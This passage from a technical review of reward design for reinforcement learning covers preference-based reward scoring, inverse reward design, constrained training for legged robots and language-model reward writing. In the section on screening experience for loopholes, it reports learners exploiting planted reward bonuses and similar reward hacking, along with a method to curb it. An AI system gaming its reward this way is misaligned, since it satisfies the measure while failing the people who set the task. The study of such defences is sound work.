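The first user study used the Hungry-Thirsty grid. Eleven practitioners repeatedly chose the better of two finished rewards, given a ranking of 12 trajectories that represented an expert's preferences. Each participant made some choices with only the ranking, some with the score for each reward added, and some with both the score and a chart of where the rankings differed. A choice was correct if policies trained on the chosen reward did better on the task metric than policies trained on the other.

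| Help given | Correct choices | Average time | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 661 seconds | 3.19 |
| Score | 93% | 334 seconds | 1.96 |
| Score and chart | 95% | 393 seconds | 1.83 |

The improvement in choices was statistically significant, but the time saved wasn't, and the times don't include ranking the trajectories. Without help, 55% of the participants did no better than guessing, while three made no mistakes.

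Most of the choices were between a reward that worked and one that almost completely failed. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the better reward averaged about 30 to 52 steps without hunger, while those trained on the worse one averaged 1 or 2. The study therefore doesn't show whether the score helps people choose between two fairly good rewards, which is the usual choice late in tuning.

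The researchers had also generated the "expert's" ranking from the task metric, and they used the same metric to decide which choices were correct, so participants with the score were in effect seeing a summary of the correct answers. The result shows that practitioners follow the score and that it identified rewards that trained well, but not how well the method works with a real person's inconsistent preferences.

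Twelve trajectories seem to be enough to score a reward in this small world. The researchers scored 54 rewards using 12 trajectories and again using 1,200, and the two sets of scores had an average tau of 0.83, which means they ranked roughly nine in ten pairs of rewards in the same order. With 25 trajectories, tau rose to 0.93. They recommend choosing different kinds of trajectories, for example some from partly trained policies, because similar trajectories can't reveal faults in the reward that appear only in other kinds.

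### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a more realistic test, in which 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward themselves. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and could change the weights as often as they liked.

Six participants saw the score after every change and five didn't. Both groups saw the returns that their weights gave to the two trajectories in each pair, so those without the score could count the disagreements themselves. The experiment therefore tested whether seeing a summary score helped. It had no group that tuned without an expert's preferences.

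The researchers then trained five policies on each final reward with the SAC algorithm and ran 125 landings. On average, policies trained on rewards tuned with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Participants had made an average of 44 changes with the score and 50 without it. Those with the score also reported about 30% less mental workload.

| Score of final reward | Landings on the pad | Saw the score? | Changes made |
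|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99% | Yes | 89 |
| 0.76 | 100% | Yes | 80 |
| 0.75 | 60% | Yes | 19 |
| 0.73 | 17% | Yes | 55 |
| 0.68 | 0% | No | 8 |
| 0.64 | 99% | No | 86 |
| 0.62 | 100% | Yes | 5 |
| 0.61 | 0% | No | 21 |
| 0.42 | 0% | Yes | 16 |
| 0.41 | 0% | No | 54 |
| 0.24 | 0% | No | 79 |

The averages don't show how uneven the results were. Four of the five people without the score produced a reward that never led to a landing on the pad, while the fifth person's reward led to one almost every time. The difference between the groups was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. With so few people, one or two different results could have changed the conclusion.

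The table also shows that no reward scoring below 0.6 worked. Above 0.6, the score predicted success poorly, since one reward at 0.68 failed completely and another at 0.62 succeeded every time.

Those two rewards had the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and landing. The one that failed penalised tilting more and also subtracted 0.1 for each step with an engine on. A safe landing earned 20 points more than a crash. With the discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for firing the main engine for 110 steps is slightly larger than the discounted value of those 20 points at the end. This may explain the failure, and it is the same kind of mistake as doubling the energy weight in the cube example.

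The reward that scored 0.73 but led to only 17% success gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This describes a large part of the task but gives an untrained lander very little to learn from. The score measures how well a reward matches the expert's preferences, not how easy it is to learn from.

### Learning the weights from the same preferences

Forty or fifty rounds of adjustment is a lot of work, so the same researchers developed Soft-TAC, which adjusts the reward automatically. The score itself is unsuitable for this because it stays constant until a pair changes order and then jumps. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth curve and maximises the average of

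y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

over all pairs. G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, and y is 1 if the person chose the first trajectory and −1 if they chose the second. A larger α makes the curve steeper, so that the average approaches the original score (if there are no ties).

Cross-entropy, the usual alternative to Soft-TAC, fits the probability formula that Christiano and colleagues used. Suppose the reward's ranking of a pair contradicts the person's choice by 5 points. Cross-entropy pushes the difference in returns back with a strength of about 0.99, compared with 0.0002 for Soft-TAC with α = 1. Ignoring the pair is sensible if the person clicked the wrong button, but if the person was right, Soft-TAC may never correct the error.

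The researchers prove that Soft-TAC tolerates random labelling errors as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong, but the proof applies as α grows without limit and assumes that at least one available reward fits all the true preferences. The experiments used α = 1, and the best reward learned for Lunar Lander scored 0.88.

The table shows the results in four simulations. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target, Hopper is a one-legged robot, and Gran Turismo 7 is a racing game. Higher numbers are better, except for lap time.

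| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Only the difference in lap time between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy was statistically significant. In the first three tasks, the default hand-written reward did much better than either learned reward, though it had an advantage in Reacher and Hopper, where it was also the measure of performance. In Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC did about as well as the participants who had tuned with the score, without their manual work.

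The racing result comes from a narrower problem than the others, because the program learned only the weight on progress along the track. Soft-TAC produced a weight of about 7 and cross-entropy about 0.5, because a few pairs that the reward couldn't fit kept the cross-entropy weight low. The researchers again generated the preferences from the measure of success, labelling the faster lap as better. The learned weight also gave faster laps than the default on a second track with a very different layout.

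For driving style, people ranked races from aggressive to timid, and the program learned the weights for overtaking and collisions. Cars trained to be aggressive averaged 24 collisions and left the track about 8 times, while timid cars averaged 1 collision and left it 0.6 times. Yet the rewards for timid driving scored about −0.27, meaning they disagreed with the human ranking more often than they agreed. The program couldn't make either weight negative and had to leave the other terms fixed, which may be why no timid reward scored higher. An engineer who rejected every reward with a negative score would have rejected these, even though they produced timid driving.

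### Could a designer overfit to the score?

An engineer who keeps changing weights until the score rises is still tuning by trial and error, but is judging each change by the score instead of the robot's behaviour. The default Lunar Lander reward scores only 0.62, although policies trained on it always land on the pad. The ten rewards learned with Soft-TAC score between 0.81 and 0.88, but their policies reach the pad only 70% of the time on average. An engineer choosing by score alone would therefore reject the default reward, even though it is the best one available.

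One reason is that every pair counts equally. The expert also compared failures with each other, and ranked a quick crash above a long hover that ended in a crash because the quick crash saved fuel. A reward that misranks such a pair is penalized as much as one that ranks a crash above a landing. The engineer could give important pairs more weight, but would then have to choose another set of weights.

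A small set of pairs is also easy to fit by chance. Each pair puts one condition on the eight Lunar Lander weights. If 15 preferences were decided by coin toss, and the pairs had no special structure, there would still be about a 60% chance that some choice of weights satisfied all of them. With 30 pairs, the chance is about 0.4%. A perfect score on 15 pairs would therefore be weak evidence that the weights are right, especially after dozens of changes. The engineer can guard against this by setting some pairs aside and checking the score on them once, after tuning.

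Holding pairs back doesn't help with behaviour that appears in none of them. In the driving example, a crash penalty of 91 gives a perfect score on all six pairs. Yet a car that crashes on 9% of its trips earns an average of about 0.9 under this reward, which is more than it would earn by staying parked. The score can't fall until somebody adds such a car to the comparison. The Mirage reward went undetected for the same reason, and a learner that searches hard for reward is likely to find behaviour that nobody thought to compare. An engineer could add trajectories from each newly trained policy to the set and ask the expert to rank them, but this requires the training runs that the score was meant to avoid.

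It is also unclear whether a high score protects against overfitting to a learner. The score doesn't depend on any learning algorithm, so tuning against it can't favour one directly. But the Lunar Lander rewards were tested only with SAC, and other algorithms may be affected by changes that the score ignores. For example, dividing all the values of P20's final reward in the Hungry-Thirsty study by 100 would not change its score, but might have let DDQN succeed.

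## Trials of methods that rely less on hand-tuned weights

A preference score can show that a reward's weights are wrong, but the engineer still has to find better ones unless a method such as Soft-TAC fits them to the same preferences. Other researchers have tried to make the exact weights matter less. Some treat the engineer's reward as evidence of what the engineer wants. Others replace most of the reward with physical limits, demonstrations or a learned model. All of these methods still need input from the designer, and a mistake in that input can do as much damage as a wrong weight.

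### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot shouldn't take its reward literally. In their example, an engineer tunes a delivery robot's reward on dirt paths and lawns, and the robot later comes across lava. The reward has no term for lava, so the robot drives through it whenever that is shorter. The engineer chose the weights because they produced good behaviour in the test scenes, so they are evidence of what the engineer wants in scenes like those, but not of what the engineer thinks about lava.

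In their model, the return of a trajectory is w · φ, where φ counts features such as the number of grass cells crossed and w holds the weight on each feature. Let w* be the weights the engineer really wants, w̃ the weights the engineer wrote, and φ̃ the average feature counts when the robot follows w̃ in the test scene. The model assumes that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

so the engineer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour the engineer really values. The number β expresses the engineer's reliability. At β = 0 the engineer picks weights at random, and at a high β the engineer nearly always picks weights that work well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

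P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w* · φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the engineer could have written.

Suppose a robot can reach its target over 6 cells of dirt or 4 cells of grass. Each dirt cell carries a penalty of 1, and the true penalty for grass is unknown. Half of the rewards the engineer could have written send the robot over the dirt, including the one the engineer chose. If the true penalty for grass is 2 per cell, the dirt route has a total reward of −6 and the grass route −8. With β = 1, the chance of the engineer writing a reward that leads over the dirt is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 88%. If the true penalty for grass is 1, that chance is only 12%. The engineer's choice is therefore evidence for the higher penalty, by about seven to one.

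No route in the test scene crosses lava, so the lava count is always zero and the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor Z. The same calculation therefore leaves every value of the lava weight as plausible as it was before, assuming that weight was unrelated to the weights on dirt and grass.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Suppose that in a new scene the robot must choose between a short route with 4 cells of dirt and 2 of lava, and a long route with 10 cells of dirt. Three values for a lava cell are equally plausible.

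| Value of a lava cell | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| 10 | 16 | −10 |
| Average return | −4 | −10 |
| Worst return | −24 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average return drives through the lava, because averaging over the plausible rewards is the same as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case return, which is the long way around the lava. They acknowledge that the robot would also take the long route if the unknown cells contained gold.

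Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Subtracting the same feature counts from every option doesn't change which has the best average, but it can change which has the best worst case. If the designer sets one of two options to zero by subtracting its feature counts from both, the robot picks that option unless the other beats it under every plausible reward. The researchers got the best results by measuring each option against the average feature counts from the training scene.

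The method was tested in grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easiest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava. In another, two sensors agreed on every training cell but disagreed on lava, where one sensor's reading resembled its reading for the target. In the hardest versions, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell and had no lava indicator.

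Robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target.

The researchers picked the best of several planning methods after comparing them in the same grid world, which may make the results look better than they would elsewhere. They also chose the rewards themselves or drew them at random, so the experiments don't test whether real engineers make mistakes in the way the model assumes.

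The method assumes that the engineer approved the right behaviour in the test scenes. If the engineer missed a fault there, the method infers that the faulty behaviour was intended. It can protect a robot from unfamiliar terrain, but it wouldn't correct a driving reward that already ranks a crash above parking in familiar traffic.

### One reward for each scene

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* uses the same inference to make tuning easier. The engineer tunes a separate reward for each scene, and the program combines them:

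P(w* | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w*) · P(w̃₁ | w*) · … · P(w̃_N | w*)

The robot then plans with the average of the inferred weights.

Handling scenes separately could make tuning easier. Suppose one in five slider settings works in each of five scenes, and whether a setting works in one scene is independent of whether it works in the others. Then only about one setting in 3,000 works in all five, but an engineer who handles each scene separately only has to find one of the one-in-five settings that work there.

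In the first user study, 30 people recruited online set weights for a grid world with five scenes. In the second, 60 people tuned a simulated arm that had to move around a person and a vase. They set four weights, for the arm's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Everyone tried both methods. Averaged over the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time and produced 69.8% less regret in new scenes. Regret is the true return the robot loses by not behaving optimally.

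To check whether the improvement came from the inference rather than from separating the scenes, the researchers also applied the inference to rewards that people had tuned for all the scenes at once. This reduced the regret in the grid world, but designing a reward for each scene separately still did better.

In follow-up studies in the grid world, the advantage of separate design was clearest when each scene contained three or four of the five terrain types. When every scene contained all five, the two methods did about equally well, because each scene was then about as complicated as the whole problem. With three, seven or nine scenes instead of five, the difference in time was not significant, although separate design still led to less regret.

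The participants saw the path they were supposed to reproduce, so the studies tested whether people could find weights for a known behaviour. Engineers often have to decide what the right behaviour is. Participants also tuned by trial and error within each scene, and any situation missing from all the scenes would remain untested.

### Finding the next scene to test

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the remaining uncertainty about the reward to look for missing situations. After each revision, a program proposes a new scene and the designer writes a reward that works there. The program chooses the scene with the largest expected information gain:

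gain(M) = H(w) − E[H(w | the designer's answer in scene M)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and it equals one bit if two rewards are equally plausible. A scene where both make the car drive the same way has a gain of zero. If one reward makes the car overtake and the other makes it brake, the designer's answer can show which is right.

In one simulation, a car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six weighted terms. There were about 274,000 possible scenes for development and 91,000 for testing. In each round, the program drew 64 scenes at random, compared them using 500 plausible rewards, and proposed the most informative scene.

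This could help with the rare faults that ordinary tuning misses. Suppose a fault shows up in one scene out of 200. A designer who looks at nine random scenes has about a 4% chance of seeing it. Over nine rounds, the program examines 576 scenes and has about a 94% chance of including at least one with the fault. But the designer sees the fault only if the program ranks that scene first, which requires the plausible rewards to disagree there.

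In tests with simulated designers, informative scenes led to less regret than random scenes or the most crowded ones. Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution then designed rewards over four rounds. Violations fell into seven kinds, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The rewards designed with informative scenes caused the fewest violations on average.

The experts also judged some proposed scenes to be clear failures even though the car broke none of the seven rules. In several, it narrowly avoided a collision. A program that searched only for rule violations would have missed these failures. However, the sample was small, and all the scenes came from one simple traffic simulation.

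The designer has to recognise bad driving on sight, and the simulator has to include the situations that matter. If the simulator has no pedestrians, the program can't propose a scene with one. Each proposal also requires planning 32,000 drives (500 rewards in 64 scenes), which took about four minutes. If every drive needed a one-minute training run, a single proposal would take about 22 days of computing. He and Dragan leave open how to combine their method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

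### Limits instead of penalties

Engineers often add a penalty because they want to keep some quantity within bounds, such as a motor's torque. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them state the bound directly:

maximise J(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every limit k

J is the average return of policy π, Cₖ is the quantity to keep down and dₖ is its limit.

In the cube example, lifting used 30 units of energy and hovering used 5. If the engineer replaces the energy penalty with a limit of 35 units, lifting returns 80 and hovering returns 38, so lifting is better. If the limit is 25, lifting exceeds it and only hovering is allowed. A bad limit can therefore cause the same failure as a bad weight, but an engineer can choose a sensible limit by measuring how much energy one lift takes.

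In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas in simulation with three reward terms and 11 limits. The reward terms encouraged each robot to follow speed commands, use little torque and move smoothly. Some limits capped how often something could happen, such as body parts other than the feet touching something (at most 2.5% of time steps). Others capped an average, such as foot-slipping speed (at most 0.2 metres per second for the four-legged robots).

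Their algorithm maximises

J(π) + Σ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π)) / t

The logarithm falls steeply as a policy approaches a limit. With t = 100, its slope rises from 0.1 at a margin of 0.1 to 10 at a margin of 0.001. A limit therefore works like a penalty whose weight rises automatically near the boundary. An untrained policy usually breaks some limits, so the algorithm starts with looser limits and tightens them as the policy improves.

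Kim and colleagues compared the two ways of tuning in a small example. They started with a robot that was rewarded only for speed and low torque, then tried to stop unwanted body contact, reduce slipping and produce a trot.

| | Adding penalties | Adding limits |
|---|---|---|
| Values tried for body contact | 1; 100; 10,000 | 2.5% |
| Values tried for slipping | 1; 100; 10,000; 1,000 | 0.1 m/s |
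| Values tried for the trot | 100; 10,000 | 2.5% |
| Tuning rounds | 9 | 3 |
| Final slipping speed | 0.12 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Final speed reward | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Teaching the trot increased slipping from 0.09 to 0.12 metres per second with penalties, which could have required another round of tuning. With limits, slipping rose from 0.05 to 0.09 but stayed below the limit of 0.1. The comparison of nine tuning rounds with three is weaker evidence, because it comes from one demonstration by the method's inventors. An engineer who began with penalties of 10,000 would have needed fewer rounds.

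In a more informative test, the researchers tuned a 12-term reward for one four-legged robot, Raibo, and reused it for ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. ANYmal C followed commands poorly and held its joints far from their normal positions. The same weights no longer balanced the terms, because the terms had different typical sizes on the new body. The version with limits transferred well.

On Raibo itself, the 12-term reward did better at first, with a speed-tracking error of 0.36 compared with 0.50 for the version with limits. Kim and colleagues then reduced the latter's error to 0.37 by switching to a bell-shaped speed term and choosing new weights. Designers who use limits therefore still have to choose the right shape for the remaining reward terms.

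They also tested two of the four-legged robots outdoors. In 25 minutes of data from Raibo, the joints exceeded their position range 0.7% of the time, their speed range 0.1% and their torque range 0.2%, all below the 2.5% limit.

### What still has to be tuned

Kim and colleagues changed only one reward weight between robots, the weight on torque. But even after an automatic correction for mass, that weight ranged from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for a small robot called Mini-cheetah.

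The researchers also set several limits by judgement. They chose Atlas's hip range after watching online videos of the robot, based some speed limits on training logs, and adjusted foot height to each robot's size. The algorithm's settings matter too. When they raised t from 100 to 1,000, a measure of unwanted body movement reached 0.45, above its limit of 0.35.

A limit on an average still allows brief extremes. If the limit on a foot's average slipping speed is 0.1 metres per second, the foot can slip at 1 metre per second for a tenth of the time. Rare events cause a different problem. An engineer could limit a self-driving car to one crash in 100,000 trips, which makes the accepted risk much clearer than a collision penalty does. But at that crash rate, about 90% of batches of 10,000 simulated trips would contain no crash, so the algorithm would have little to learn from.

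The designer needs to know which quantities matter and what values are acceptable. Mistakes are then made in setting limits on those quantities instead of in choosing weights, and they are easier to find. An engineer can measure whether lifting the feet 7 centimetres gets a robot over a kerb, but can't check a penalty weight of 10,000 that way.

### Constraints and short rewards for humanoids

*ECO* (2026) replaces an energy penalty with an energy limit for humanoid walking. Its researchers had found that searching over reward weights was an inefficient way to save energy, since the weights don't correspond directly to physical quantities. They also tried limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot height, but had difficulty transferring these from four-legged robots, which are easier to constrain because they balance on a much larger area. The researchers warn that too many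 limits may make a good policy harder to find.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) limits jerky movement at each time step, with separate limits for the upper and lower body. The resulting policies worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid on various terrains, but the paper still describes constrained training for humanoid hardware as an open challenge. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the weighted penalties but has the training algorithm adapt their weights. The engineer no longer sets each weight by hand but still has to decide what to penalise.

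Another approach is to use fewer reward terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms and instead uses a compact set built mainly around following speed commands. The researchers used these terms with two humanoids, the G1 and the T1, and three learning algorithms. This is encouraging evidence against overfitting to a single learner, although the same terms may still need different weights. They also varied the simulated physics and pushed the robots during training, so some of the robustness came from the simulator rather than the reward.

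*OmniRetarget* (2025) uses only five reward terms to train humanoids to move and handle objects. The robots follow reference motions, which the researchers clean up before training. They argue that earlier projects needed many extra terms to compensate for errors in the references, such as badly timed foot contacts.

This moves much of the design work into the reference motions. The designer has to supply a motion that the robot can physically perform and that shows the intended task. A shorter reward wouldn't have helped Bora's humanoid, whose reference motion was physically impossible.

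### Using a learned reward with new objects

A reward learned from demonstrations can depend too much on the objects in them. If a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, the robot may learn to pack paintbrushes and ignore modelling clay. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to work out the purpose behind the demonstrations.

The language model receives descriptions of the demonstrations and of other trajectories in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. It uses the differences to write a short statement of intent, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, such as clay, the language model decides whether it plays the same role as an object from training, such as a paintbrush. If it does, the program scores the clay as though it were the paintbrush. If not, the program treats the clay as irrelevant. The learned reward stays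 the same in both cases.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects. They measured how often the reward favoured the better of two trajectories. GIFT did about 20% better than the next-best method at packing a bag and storing things in a drawer, and about 7% better at placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods compared objects by appearance or by name, or used a language model without a statement of intent. On a real Franka arm, GIFT also gave higher scores to packing clay and storing a phone than to handling distracting objects.

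The researchers defined the intents behind the preferences in the simulated tests, so the results don't show how well GIFT handles people who disagree or change their minds. The researchers also supplied the names of the objects, whereas a real robot would have to recognise the objects first.

With inverse reward design, a robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava because its value is unknown. GIFT instead uses general knowledge to guess an unfamiliar object's role, which allows the robot to handle useful new objects. But GIFT can only match a new object to one from training or ignore it, so it may treat a new kind of hazard as irrelevant. The designer also needs demonstrations that make the purpose clear, and the language model can still misinterpret them.

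### Screening experience for loopholes

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to stop a robot from learning a loophole after it has found one. Their program first learns to predict rewards from a set of experience that contains no loopholes. When the robot later receives a reward that differs a lot from the prediction, the program makes two temporary copies of the learner. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, then scores both resulting policies using its existing estimates:

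score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ̂ₙ

Each r̂ is a predicted reward, and Q̂ₙ is the estimated return from step n onwards. The program keeps the new experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score.

In one test, a simulated arm is supposed to reach a target but can also earn a single bonus of 50 by staying in a small hidden region for 15 frames. A learner trained on experience of earning the bonus heads for the hidden region. The existing estimates don't include the bonus, so the new policy scores worse than one that reaches for the target, and the program discards the experience.

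Opryshko and colleagues planted different loopholes in two simulated running robots. Certain combinations of speed and contact force or body position triggered false sensor readings that added a bonus to the reward. Over ten runs of each task, their method performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learner exploited the loopholes. Their method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

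They also prove that if each score is within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the true return of the predicted policy by at most 2ε, because one score may be ε too high and the other ε too low. The method does not guarantee that ε is small.

Training the learner on the initial reward predictions, without ever updating them, worked nearly as well as the full method. This simpler method matched the learner trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks. It failed where the predictions contained errors, so the full method's main advantage is in those cases.

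The method needs trusted data, though not a trusted policy for the robot to stay close to. For the three simulated robots, data from random movement was enough because such movement was unlikely to trigger the bonuses. For four grid worlds, the researchers collected the data in versions with the loophole removed, which an engineer can build only if they already know about the loophole.

The method also can't correct a fault that it learns to value from the initial data. A bicycle moving at random would sometimes move towards its goal and earn reward, so the program would learn to value progress and could still allow riding in circles. Opryshko and colleagues give a similar example from a boat-racing game, where the player collects boosts instead of finishing the course. They recommend combining their method with better reward design.

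### Reward models that watch video

Some researchers replace the written reward with a vision-language model, which takes video and text as input. One such model, RoboReward, rates a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model to rate single videos, compare pairs of videos and judge answers to questions about them.

The training labels contradicted each other in about 20% of the pairs, where the video that won the direct comparison had the lower rating. Wang and colleagues corrected the ratings to match the comparisons. Suppose four videos, ordered from worst to best by the comparisons, have ratings of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The program replaces the 3 and the 2 with their average, 2.5, which it rounds to 3.

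The table compares models with 4 billion parameters and GPT-5-mini, the larger model that supplied the training labels. Rating accuracy is 100 for perfect ratings and falls as the average error rises.

| Model | Rating accuracy | Correct comparisons | Ratings and comparisons agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 72.6 | 63.1% | 57.3% |
| New labels, uncorrected | 73.2 | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| New labels, corrected, with a second training stage | 74.5 | 81.4% | 71.9% |
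| GPT-5-mini | 74.5 | 81.7% | 68.1% |

Most of the improvement over RoboReward came from training on comparisons, which RoboReward's training didn't include. The correction and second training stage mainly made the model more consistent. Even then, its ratings and comparisons disagreed in about 28% of cases. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the correction assumes the comparisons are right. On 1,000 examples, the correlation with human judgements was 0.42 for the model's ratings and 0.55 for its comparisons.

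Wang and colleagues also used the model to improve a program that predicts videos of robots carrying out instructions. Three people preferred the results to those obtained with RoboReward in about 69% of 68 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 80%. The program only generated videos, so the test doesn't show whether a robot could learn a task safely from these rewards.

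A learned reward model saves the designer from choosing weights for each task, but the designer has to trust its scores for videos unlike those it was trained on. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable those scores will be, because reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring behaviour, including behaviour that the model scores highly by mistake, such as opening the wrong drawer in the *CriticHack* experiments.

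## Benchmarks of reward tuning by language models

A language model can also take over the tuning by writing the reward function as code and revising it after each round of training. It can repeat this process hundreds of times.

### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a short task description and the relevant parts of the simulator's source code, without the existing reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions. *Eureka* trained a policy on each one that ran, scored the policies with the benchmark's own task metric, kept the best reward and asked GPT-4 for 16 revisions of it. Each search lasted five rounds, with five searches per task. GPT-4 therefore wrote about 400 rewards for each task, whereas the experts whom Booth and colleagues observed tried about four in an hour.

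Eureka gives the language model a record of how each reward term changed during training, along with the score, because the score alone doesn't show why a reward failed. For example, if a reaching term rose from 0.2 to 0.9 while a grasping term stayed at zero, this would suggest that the robot gets to the object and then hovers. On nine of the tasks, leaving out the record of reward terms lowered the average score by 28.6%.

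The researchers report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because they also report that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all 9 tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total. The comparison should have favoured the experts in one respect, since it used PPO settings tuned for their rewards.

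The task metric didn't capture everything people wanted. In another test, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what should change. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting gait to the one from Eureka's original reward, even though it was slower.

### Eight rewards for pressing a button

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of an actual Eureka search, in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed the checks for coding errors. The program then trained one PPO policy on each reward for a million time steps.

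The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka discarded the other seven rewards and showed the language model how the terms of the best one had developed, including those for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it. The language model used this to revise the reward for the next round.

Such a wide spread seems normal. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average reward function its system wrote failed, so finding a good one took several runs.

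Choosing the best of eight rewards also favors those whose training runs happened to go well. Suppose all eight were equally good, with an average success rate of 60% and a typical variation of 15 percentage points between training runs. The best of the eight would score about 81% on average. Luck of that size can't explain a range from 89% to 0%, but it could easily determine which of two similar rewards is chosen. Training with each reward several times would reduce the problem but take several times as much computation.

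### Comparing the methods

Since Eureka, researchers have published many variations on the loop, usually tested with different language models, learning algorithms and tasks. In October 2026, *Bird's-Eye View* introduced BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design), which implements 14 published methods as settings of a single program.

The researchers compared six of these methods on 21 simulated tasks. Ten were robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a drawer. Five used simple robots in the MuJoCo simulator, four came from Assistax, where a robot cares for a patient, and two were walking and crawling in HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, one for each of eight rewards in five rounds, except with a method called CARD, which trained only four.

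REvolve did best overall, although RDA beat it on HumanoidBench. None of the other methods consistently beat another. REvolve keeps several groups of reward functions and combines parts of good ones, whereas Eureka revises only the current best one. In the original version of REvolve, people judged the policies, but BIRD tested a version that used an automatic score.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to three of the methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

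- showing the language model the last four turns of its work
- summarising the feedback it receives
- scoring each policy by task success
- saving the policy at intervals during training and using the version with the highest return under its own reward

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would still look helpful by chance when judged by 95% confidence intervals. Four looked helpful, which is more than that, but one of the four could be a false alarm.

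Revising rewards also mattered less than the early work suggested. Ma, Liang and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 rewards beat 32 rewards written without revision. In BIRD, writing 16 rewards at once worked about as well as writing 16 over several rounds on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. Several rounds did better on the other three, which were among the harder tasks. On many easy tasks, most of the benefit came from trying enough rewards and keeping the best.

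### Two simple recipes

The BIRD researchers also built two methods from RDA, which has a language model judge videos of the robot. They tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one, which they named ERA-U, scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1. ERA-U makes five changes to RDA, such as having the language model describe its design before writing the code and keeping the current reward unless a new one beats it. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks rewards by the benchmark's own measure instead of the video judge.

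ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second overall among the eight methods. They kept these positions when the researchers left out every task used during development, so the result isn't only due to fitting those tasks. But earlier methods had the highest average score on seven of the 20 tasks where the methods' scores differed.

It is harder to say why ERA-U works. An earlier configuration with most of the same features led RDA by only 0.01. The final version changed which saved policy it used, no longer ended training early, and trained for about three times as many steps. The researchers tuned the search method itself by trial and error, and any of these changes could have caused the improvement.

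The loop improved policies without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmarks' hand-written reference rewards, which the language model never saw. On Meta-World, the average EPIC distance to the reference reward rose slightly over five rounds for all four methods tested. This doesn't show that the rewards got worse, because a reference reward also contains one designer's guesses about how to help a robot learn. The measurement also used movements from competent policies, which can hide faults in how a reward scores other movements, as Gleave and colleagues found with the Mirage reward.

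### Do high scores mean good behaviour?

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips of trained robots to check whether the scores reflected good behaviour. They judged whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely the two agreed on the order of the clips.

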